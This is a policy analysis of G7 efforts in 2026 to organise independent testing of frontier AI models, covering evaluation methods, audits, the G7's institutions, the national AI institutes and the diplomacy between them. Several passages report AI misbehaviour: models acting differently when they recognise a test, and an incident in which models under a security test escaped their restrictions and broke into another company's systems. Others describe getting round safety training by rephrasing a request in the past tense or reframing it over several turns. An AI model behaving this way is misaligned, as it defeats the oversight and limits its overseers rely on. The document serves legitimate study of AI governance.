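# How the G7 could organise the testing of frontier AI models around existing evaluators

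## What third-party evaluation is, and what kind of body the G7 is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build such models and test each one for dangerous abilities and faults before releasing it. Some of the models are also tested by third-party evaluators, which are organisations that neither developed the model nor are controlled by its developer. Some of these evaluators are public institutes that a government runs or mandates, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and others are non-profits or private firms. Most third-party testing depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. During 2026 France tried to get the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of rich democracies, to organise this testing jointly. Whether that could work depends on what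 a test can establish about a model and on what the G7 is able to do.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits a developer uses to try to prevent misuse. An evaluation is much like an exam, in which someone sets the model questions or tasks and marks the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year, shows that most of the difficulty lies before and after the marking.

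Evaluators start with a risk and describe how it could lead to harm, specifying who the attacker is, what that person cannot do today, and what help from a model would change that. The choice of attacker shapes the test. If the concern is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. Testing the harmful act itself would often be dangerous, so evaluators use proxies, which are safer tasks that require similar skills. They then have to gather evidence that success on the proxy tracks the real danger.

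The tasks range from short written questions to long jobs on a computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and look for ways around its safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies and red-teaming cost far more than automated tests, so the institute planned to run the automated tests first and reserve human effort for areas where the results were worrying.

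The next step is elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and a computing budget to bring out a model's full capability. A model that fails a task when someone just types in the question may succeed with web access, software that lets it retry, or some extra training. A determined attacker would try all of these, so an evaluator who does not will underestimate the danger. The institute admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it had reached the limit of what a model can do. Evaluators would overestimate a model if they tuned their prompts on the same tasks they later scored, so they keep separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

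Human experts can do the scoring, or another AI model can do it using a marking scheme that experts wrote. The score needs a baseline, usually the performance of people or of earlier models. Evaluators then interpret what the result means for the risk. They may use a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government requires further measures. The institute aimed to settle in advance which results would count as crossing that threshold.

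A simulated network attack illustrates all of these steps. UK AISI built a mock corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could break into an organisation by itself. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and a model's score is the number of steps it completes. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

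Those averages depend on the token budget. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. According to the institute's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Opus 4.6 averaged only 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. Using the larger budget took no particular skill, but an evaluator with a tenth of the money would have described a much weaker attacker. The human baseline is also uncertain, since the institute's article estimates that the whole attack would take an expert 20 hours, while the paper estimates 14.

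The institute concluded from this result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had given it access to the network. The institute did not claim more because the mock network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Failures also need careful interpretation. The model did not finish a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT section, so its skill with industrial equipment remains largely unknown.

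Better test design will not remove all of this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between models' test results before release and their performance in the real world, noting that error-prone models have matched more reliable ones on benchmarks and that no set of tests can anticipate every use. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past a model's safety training. In an early account, UK AISI declined to treat independent evaluation as certification that a system is safe, because it considered the science too young. If a G7 scheme promised safety certificates, it would promise more than the evaluators themselves claimed to deliver.

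### Testing a model and auditing a company

Capability, behaviour and safeguards need different tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. For hacking, the 32-step attack tests capability by measuring how far the model gets when someone directs it to attack. To test behaviour, evaluators would give the model a routine job and check whether it breaks into systems nobody asked it to touch. To test safeguards, they would leave them switched on and try to persuade the version meant for the public to help with an attack. Evaluators want the safeguards switched off when they measure capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

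Behaviour is probably the hardest to test, because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that because models are aware of their situation, evaluators are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, was less pessimistic in the same report. He thought there was already fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, but warned that results may be a poor guide to behaviour outside the settings tested. Safeguard tests can overstate a model's safety if they count only refusals to single prompts, because a model may refuse a dangerous request at first and give way after a user has reframed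 it several times. Anthropic raised this problem in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

An audit examines the company rather than the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as a formal review of an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures, typically by an independent third party. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing models alone cannot establish whether a developer is safe. A company can do harm with a model it uses only internally, let someone steal the model, or press a good testing team to sign off early to meet a launch date. None of this would appear in a model's score on a simulated attack. An auditor would look for it in governance records, security arrangements and staff interviews, and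 would check the company's claims against that evidence. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate models and so have a professional interest in more such work, but their point about what model tests leave out holds regardless.

The terms "evaluation" and "audit" do not yet have settled meanings. The 2025 safety report lists audits as one kind of evaluation, while Brundage and colleagues treat evaluation as one part of an audit. The distinction is also blurring in practice. In September 2026, more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it and examine its training, deployment and oversight practices as well as its models. OpenAI has since agreed to give four evaluators access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according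 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

At the White House in September 2026, six US companies signed a voluntary document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This wording seems to let each company choose an evaluation, which is narrower than an audit. A G7 text that covered only model testing would leave out how developers run their own organisations.

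### What an outsider adds

Developers already run most of these tests themselves. The fullest account of why they would pay for or permit outside tests is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. It uses "assessment" for several kinds of outside work, including document reviews that don't involve using the model, but does not cover wider company audits. It says such assessments can confirm a developer's findings, test their robustness by other methods, or supplement the developer's own staff.

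Confirmation means checking the developer's own evaluation. An assessor may rerun selected tests, which is most useful where the developer reports that its model fell just short of a dangerous threshold. Such reruns have exposed coding errors, biased scoring and results that changed with small alterations to a prompt. The assessor may instead review the method, asking, for example, whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. A review on paper can catch a badly designed test but will miss mistakes in how the developer ran it. In the broadest form of confirmation, the assessor examines the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, looking for gaps such as treating an absence of evidence as proof of safety.

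Robustness assessments let the outside evaluator choose the method. They include attempts to break a model's safeguards. The forum's examples of evaluators include METR, a non-profit which has its own tasks for measuring whether models can do AI research unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developer. Confidence in a conclusion rises when different methods support it, and when they don't, the developer learns something its own tests missed. These assessments take time and require people who know both the models and the danger in question, and the forum concedes that such people are scarce.

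In supplementation, an outsider helps the developer with its own evaluation. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer's staff lack the knowledge to write, or extra testers might join for a few busy weeks before a launch. This improves the evaluation, but no outsider checks the developer's claims.

A government deciding what to rely on should weigh these three kinds of assessment differently. Supplementation gives it no independent finding, while confirmation gives it one only within the limits set by the developer's choice of tests. Robustness testing comes closest to what a regulator would want, but requires the most access and time from the developer. The forum writes for the companies under test, and in its account the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes.

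Incentives are another reason to use outside evaluators. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a developer has to judge whether its own product is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position. An evaluator who works with several developers can also compare them, which no single company can do. Brundage and colleagues cite some evidence that outside testing has a practical effect. Pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. State bodies can also build their knowledge of national security threats into their tests. However, outside evaluators lack a common way of working. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that no technical standards existed for tests of frontier capabilities, which made results hard to compare. Governments acting together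 might close this gap.

### The G7 and its way of working

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group began in 1975, when France hosted six of the seven at Rambouillet after the first oil shock. Canada joined a year later. The European Union attends every summit but does not count as one of the seven and never holds the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026).

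The G7 has no founding treaty or charter. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) says it has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". This informality was deliberate. According to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Helmut Schmidt, the French and German leaders who did most to found the G7, had grown tired of the formality of larger gatherings. Reformers have since proposed a permanent secretariat, including in a 2025 plan that Kirton (2026) describes, but the G7 still has none.

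The G7 has no secretariat or other permanent staff. Its presidency passes to another member each January, and the country holding it sets the priorities, hosts the meetings and supplies the resources for the year's work. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. Ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, negotiate most texts before the summit. The French programme for 2026 had seven ministerial tracks, including one for digital matters, and almost 60 working groups.

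Members usually decide by consensus, so one firm refusal can stop a joint text. The 2025 and 2026 summits both ended without a general communiqué, according to CFR's *What Does the G7 Do?* The 2026 summit at Évian still produced nine consensus documents on particular subjects, by Kauffmann and Barchiche's count in *The G7 delivered, and displayed its limitations* (2026). Members did not reach consensus on frontier testing. When the United States declined to join a text in October 2026, France could publish only a summary in the presidency's own name, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which relays a report by Politico Europe.

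G7 agreements are also not legally binding, though figures in Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) suggest that members mostly keep their promises. Average compliance was 92% for the AI commitments his research group assessed, compared with 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. The AI figure is weak evidence because it covers only four of the 127 commitments that leaders have made on AI and quantum technology since 2018. One of the four, which scored 100%, was a 2019 promise to keep exploring ways to share research and best practices. That is easier for a government to do than letting foreign officials examine an unreleased model or sharing what a test has revealed about making a weapon.

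The G7 has a better record of starting ventures that others then run. The French ministry credits it with a part in creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Such ventures can include members from outside the G7. The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Official-Level Meetings and Documents* shows that a G7 task force on chemicals in 1990–1991 had a broader membership than the group itself. At Hiroshima in 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI in cooperation with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that, unlike the G7, has a permanent staff.

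A joint testing scheme would have to follow the same pattern. The G7 can coordinate its members, get them to put up money, and endorse a test method or an institution. It has no legal existence of its own, so it cannot employ testers, sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer, or own the secure computers needed for dangerous tests. Its members' public institutes, private evaluators or some new body would have to do those things. If a developer withheld a model or ignored a bad result, enforcement would fall to national governments and the EU, under their own laws.

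The division of labour is harder because models come out all year round, while the G7 presidency changes every January, and the group's priorities and resources change with it. UK AISI found that the time for testing was so short that it had to design, review and approve its tests before a model arrived. Somebody has to keep those tests, the trained staff and the confidential findings from one year to the next.

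## What G7 governments proposed in 2026, and where agreement stopped

At the start of 2026 the G7 had one joint scheme for advanced AI, which involved no outside testing. During the year its governments considered stronger measures. Ministers promised talks on comparing risk assessments, Canada suggested an international board to examine models before their release, and France asked for a high-level group to coordinate work on frontier models. The United States joined in promising talks but would not endorse the French group, and by November France was collecting signatures outside the G7.

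### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the Italian and Canadian presidencies that followed, the G7 added a reporting framework. Developers describe how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. No government obliges a developer to take part. According to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), 19 organisations answered in the first round of April 2025 and 31 answered the revised version 2.0. The second set of answers became public on 2 October 2026. Seven Japanese companies took part each time, so the increase came from other countries.

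Readers can learn from the reports how a company says it assesses and reduces risk. They cannot tell whether its assessments are any good, because nobody outside the company has to use the model or look at the evidence. A developer that tested its model badly could still fill in the form in good faith. The rising total is also a poor measure of coverage. Only a few companies build frontier models, so most of the 31 organisations probably do not, and if one leading developer were missing, that would matter more than a dozen extra reports from smaller firms.

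The process reaches well beyond the G7. By August 2026 its Friends Group, a voluntary group of supportive governments, included 69 countries and the European Union. By October, 52 companies and organisations had joined a separate community of partners. Few of the governments in the Friends Group could test a frontier model themselves, but they can read published reports.

In 2025 the G7 did little to build on this. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from that year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The leaders' statement on AI focused on growth and competitiveness, and its main initiatives were a competition to speed up government use of AI and a plan to help smaller companies adopt it.

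### The ministers' declaration of 29 May

G7 digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and issued a joint declaration. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) describes the text as "agreed at the G7". *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the United States among the participants and confirms that the meeting adopted the declaration. The United States therefore consented to the declaration's commitments on AI.

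The G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) contains fairly few promises about testing. The ministers recognised that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and that AI systems might themselves have design flaws and security weaknesses. They wanted governments to have "an understanding of advanced AI", and they praised the revised Hiroshima framework as a way to bring different approaches to risk assessment closer together. The word "frontier" does not appear in the text, much of which concerns smaller companies, energy use and the safety of children online.

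The commitment most relevant to joint testing is to start discussions, during the French presidency, on "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". A risk assessment framework is the procedure a company or government uses to decide how dangerous a model is. If frameworks were comparable, Japanese officials could tell what British officials meant by calling a model high-risk, but they still would not have the model or the British test results. The ministers wanted the discussions to include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links public institutes in several countries.

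This was a modest but probably necessary start, because a government has little reason to rely on another country's verdict on a model if it doesn't know how that country reached it. But the ministers gave no date for a result and did not commit to adopting a common method if the discussions produced one.

### The leaders at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June and specifically mentioned frontier models in their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), most of which concerns trade, energy and imbalances in the world economy. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the statement. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information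 about frontier models "as appropriate" and to identify best practices. They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to the other G7 groups concerned.

So the leaders assigned work on frontier AI to officials responsible for the financial system, and they asked nobody to test a model. News coverage made the outcome sound broader. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters article in the Straits Times, reports that the leaders pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. That is accurate, but the work they assigned was mostly about banks, productivity and jobs.

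The finance officials had reason to worry, because cybersecurity experts feared that Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software so that defenders can fix them, could also greatly speed up attacks. But much of the discussion at Évian was about access to such models. Days earlier the US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and the leaders discussed a scheme to restore it for "trusted partners". Access was more urgent for the other members, because a government that is not allowed to use a model cannot test it either.

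At a working lunch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called regulation an imperative, as Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports. The growth statement contains no commitment to regulate frontier models.

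Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, gives a stronger account of what the leaders agreed, quoting a unanimous pledge to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models and algorithmic systems. Those words are not in the growth statement, and Bitter does not name the document they come from. The pledge may well be genuine, since Évian produced several other texts. If so, it would be the closest that G7 leaders came in 2026 to backing joint evaluation. However, the quoted words do not specify who would evaluate what, and "algorithmic systems" is broad enough to include the software behind a social media feed.

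### Canada's board and France's group

In mid-September the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said a global "technology stability" body would make sense. His model was the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for dangers to the world's financial system. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international "technology stability board". BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), a Canadian Press story, reports both remarks.

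Solomon's idea was the most ambitious that any G7 government put forward in public that year, because the board would deal with models before their release, but it was also the least developed. In the report's paraphrase, the board would "evaluate AI models for testing", which could mean running the tests or only deciding which models needed them. Solomon did not say that any other government had agreed. He had also raised AI safety with G20 countries a few days earlier, so he may not have thought of the board as a G7 body.

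France was asking for a working group of senior officials. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, told the French Senate on 4 November that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to get the G7 countries to commit to the group. Politico Europe reported her remarks, and topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) gives a full summary in Greek. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) calls the October meeting the ministers' first since May, so the September one was presumably informal. It may have been the conversation that Solomon mentioned.

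It is unclear what the French group would have done. In the Greek summary, its purpose was to assess the safety of the most advanced models and to exchange information about risks and incidents. UA.News, relaying the same Politico report, says the group would test the models. The statement France published in October gives it the much smaller job of helping the existing parts of the G7 coordinate with one another. A testing group would need staff and equipment that the G7 does not have, but members could set up a coordinating group of responsive senior officials in a week.

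### The chair's statement of 20 October

The digital and technology ministers of all seven members met online on 20 October, joined by the EU and the OECD. Five guest countries took part in a separate item on protecting young people online but not in the discussion of AI security. Afterwards France published a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. 春夏冬 describes the statement in detail, using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

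France listed two sources of danger. The models may have cybersecurity problems or behave in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of control, and malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers had described misuse in almost the same words in May, but they had not mentioned loss of control. France probably added it because of an incident in July, when, according to topontiki.gr, OpenAI models in an internal security test got past their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

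According to the statement, the ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life, and France specified that this includes the time before release. Pre-deployment testing would fit that description, but so would a developer's own internal checks, and the statement does not specifically call for outside tests. France went a little further and recorded a need for G7 members to coordinate how they understand risks and incidents and share information about them. It also claimed a distinctive role for the G7 as a place where like-minded countries could do this.

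France proposed to use organisations that already exist. Its statement describes as useful the work of members' national institutions, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, and then names several international bodies:

- the Network
- standards organisations, in particular ISO and IEC, which work worldwide, and ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, which are European
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
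- the Hiroshima reporting framework

The Network's members can test models, standards organisations can specify how a test should work, and the OECD can collect and publish what companies report. France did not say which body should do what. The choice to reuse existing work does suit Japan, as 春夏冬 points out, because it leaves the Hiroshima process in place, whereas creating a new institution would start another contest over who designs and leads it.

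The statement then turns to the G7's own machinery. A footnote lists four existing channels through which members could coordinate:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, which consists of national cybersecurity agencies
- the Cyber Expert Group, whose members come from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks, and which belongs to the finance track under the French presidency
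- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign affairs track

A serious finding could go unaddressed because responsibility is split among them. If a public institute discovered that an unreleased model could break into the payment systems of large banks, central banks would want to know so they could protect the banks, cybersecurity agencies would want the technical details, and foreign ministries might need to approach the developer's home government. The digital ministers, who oversee AI policy, have no authority over most of these bodies. Unless someone was responsible for telling all four groups, each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the problem.

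France proposed the high-level group to address this problem. Under the statement, members could consider several ways to strengthen coordination, including a dedicated group to help the different tracks work together, especially when a serious and fast-moving issue affected more than one of them. The statement does not establish the group, name its members or set a date for a decision.

### Why a chair's statement counts for less

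In a joint declaration, the ministers write as "we". The G7 works by consensus, so any minister can insist on removing a sentence, and every government has accepted the text that remains. Other governments can later quote it back to them. A chair's statement needs only the chair's approval. In it, the chairing country reports what it believes the meeting discussed, and the other members can disown any part without breaking a promise.

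France had to accept weaker wording in October than in May. In May the ministers made a small but real commitment, writing that they "will initiate discussions". In October France could record only that ministers had discussed some measures and had been able to consider some options. The October text was also in the presidency's own name, so it would lose much of its force when the presidency changed hands in little more than two months.

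Jiji Press wrote that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" and that ministers had also agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. Ministers may have said so during the meeting, but the chair's statement does not commit them to either. Jiji also reports that they discussed how to ensure rapid reporting and response after cyberattacks involving advanced AI, so the meeting apparently went into some practical detail.

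### The American refusal

Le Hénanff told the Senate that her efforts had failed because the United States preferred its own approach. According to topontiki.gr, she said Washington was not prepared at that stage to issue a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this and said France would carry on with the other Europeans. Neither secondhand account of the Politico report explains what the American assessment covers or when it will end.

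An anonymous White House official complained to Politico that France had proposed a body without clearly defined responsibilities, and feared it would create "unnecessary bureaucracy" (UA.News's English wording). The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, an initiative that brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of AI models.

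The complaint about vagueness has some merit. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the group would test models or arrange meetings, and the American officials who had to approve it may have been unsure too. But the United States could reasonably have asked France to write a clearer mandate, and neither report mentions that it did.

The charge of bureaucracy is less convincing. France had proposed using existing institutions, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a new staff or budget. A high-level group would have added a committee to the four that already deal with parts of the problem, but its purpose was to get those four to work together. The Super Intelligence Force, as the official described it, is no substitute, because it links the US government with industry and doesn't give other governments test results or warnings about incidents.

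The United States does not seem to have objected to joint language about the dangers of advanced AI, and had accepted such language in May. On 9 and 10 November the G7 foreign ministers met in Paris and issued a joint statement with a passage on advanced AI. According to Day.Az's *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb*, they warned that malicious actors could use the technology for cyberattacks and crime, and stressed the importance of security in governing it. The United States was probably willing to describe the risks together with its allies but not to accept a standing group to deal with them.

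The US refusal would weaken a joint scheme considerably, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American companies and the American institute, CAISI, has so far been one of the main public testers of their models. The other six governments could still pool what their own institutes learn, and UK AISI alone would contribute a lot. But they would be relying on companies whose own government had chosen to stay out.

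### The Paris call of 9 November

Five days after Le Hénanff's hearing, Macron met with governments and companies, many of them by video. His office, the Élysée, then announced a call for international AI security that anyone could sign later. Libnanews (2026) reports that the call's supporters back independent assessments of models, better incident reporting and a clearer division of responsibilities. Developers undertake to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The assessments should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results.

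This is more specific about testing than any of the G7 texts. Unlike a ministerial declaration, it also has the signatures of developers. The seven companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews does not name the other three, so its account does not make clear whether Google signed.

The French announcement contains no timetable or sanctions, so a company that signed could put off its first independent assessment indefinitely and risk only embarrassment. The directory is public, so it gives governments no way to exchange sensitive results in private, and those are the results that other governments would most need to see. Keeping them out of the directory makes sense, because a detailed finding about a biological weapon might help someone make one.

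The call also failed to unite the G7. Libnanews mentions no American official at the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part and warned about losing control of frontier models, but her government did not join the final document. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, explained the next day that Japan was still considering its response and that governments should not commit in advance to a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). Takaichi had similarly argued at the meeting that there could be various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight.

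Timing may have played a part. France gave notice of the meeting only late in the preceding week, according to Kihara's account in Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*. That left Japan a few days to study a text that other countries had already begun to support. Japan also has its own framework to protect, the Hiroshima process, and Takaichi used the meeting to urge other governments to make effective use of it. Her government's decision casts some doubt on the idea that one member was holding back the other six. Japan wanted to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing, and offered the expertise of its AI Safety Institute, but it was not ready to sign up to the French version.

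Other governments were more forthcoming. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, confirmed that his country supports the declaration. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise, though it is unclear from his reported remarks whether Britain signed.

### December and the American presidency

Le Hénanff proposed that the G7 resume its talks on the high-level group in December, but it is unclear whether the talks resumed. France hosted one G7 event on AI early that month, but it was a summit of competition authorities about the key inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*, 2026). The ministers had announced the summit in May as a chance to look at competition for computing power, data, energy and talent.

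The United States, which rejected the group, will hold the G7 presidency from January 2027. In their May declaration, the digital ministers welcomed that presidency and looked forward to "continued cooperation". Once the United States has finished its assessment, it could revive the subject of testing on its own terms, and a joint text drafted by Washington would carry more weight with American developers than anything France could have published alone. It could instead leave testing off the agenda, and the other six members could not put it back without American agreement.

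G7 governments can still pursue this work elsewhere. Japan wants to host an international AI summit soon. France intends to keep working through its national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, and with its European partners. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham plans to put AI near the top of its agenda. But the G20 includes China and Russia, and G7 governments would be slow to share findings about dangerous capabilities with either.

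## The evaluators a G7 system could draw on

In its October statement, France proposed relying on existing institutions, but those of the G7 members are very unequal. Britain runs a large public institute but has no major AI developer, while the United States has the leading developers and a much smaller institute. Germany opened its institute only in August 2026, and Italy has given its AI duties to two agencies that already had other work. The other evaluators are a few small specialist organisations outside government, mostly American or British.

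### Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and is part of the British science department. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Brundage and colleagues put its technical staff at more than 100. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, its budget of about £66 million a year makes it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. That is nearly twice its existing annual budget.

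The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a think tank. It found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them before releasing the model in 2025. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes its success to early political backing, freedom to operate, money and good recruits. Some of those recruits came from Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has attracted them despite paying less than private companies. It also identifies the institute's main weakness as having no legal power to make a company share a model.

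CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website. UK AISI has agreements with at least the first four. Mint reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year. UK AISI receives more than six times as much, even before converting pounds to dollars.

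The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two countries' efforts. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. CEPA reports that the United States has also run a classified benchmarking process since that month, and its funding may not come from CAISI's budget. However, Brundage and colleagues also judged that CAISI had substantially fewer resources than its counterpart.

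### Canada, France, Japan and the EU

Canada, France and Japan each have a public institute in the Network. All three and the European Commission took part in a multinational test of AI agents announced in July 2025. None of them had access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it as too dangerous to release. CEPA reports that UK AISI was then the only body outside the United States that could examine the model's safety.

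France's institute is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). In 2026 it published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice. INESIA recommends that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. This is sensible advice for any institute with less money than Britain's, and it would suit a G7 scheme, in which several governments may want the same few people to test different things.

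The Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but should withhold sensitive biological or cyber test data and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Canada's main strength is in research. When Canada and Britain described their partnership in October 2026, they credited Canada with expertise in AI research and Britain with expertise in testing and evaluation. At the Paris meeting in November, Takaichi offered other governments the expertise of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

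The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice must have independent evaluators test their models if they can find qualified ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that the small supply of evaluators may limit how much this achieves. A developer could sign the code, search for a qualified evaluator, and justifiably go without one if all of them were busy.

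The EU's law had not secured it early access to models by the summer of 2026. The EU was trying to test frontier models for cybersecurity risks, but in June there was no official word of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Bloomberg had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would receive access to Mythos, but the agency would not comment.

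### Germany and Italy

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, formally decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety institute. The institute had started work in Berlin by the end of August. It will assess the opportunities and risks that AI models create for Germany, advise the federal government, and work with European and transatlantic partners on common standards, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

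Two existing agencies form the core of AISI Deutschland in its first phase. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles attacks on AI systems and misuse of them. The Federal Network Agency, a regulator, handles unintended failures, such as a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late. dpa-AFX notes that the distinction is not always clear, and the incidents that most worried governments in 2026 belong to both categories. When a model under test broke into a real company's computers, the incident was both an unintended failure and a cyberattack. The two agencies would have to investigate such a case together.

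Bitkom, the German IT industry association, wanted Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute to follow the British model as closely as possible and to pay salaries outside the public-sector scale. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) described the institute's scope as still unsettled in August and argued for setting it up as a GmbH, a private limited company, citing pay and flexibility. Pay matters because the institute has to compete with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI for staff. Germany could probably contribute first to cyber testing, because BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, already has experts in cybersecurity.

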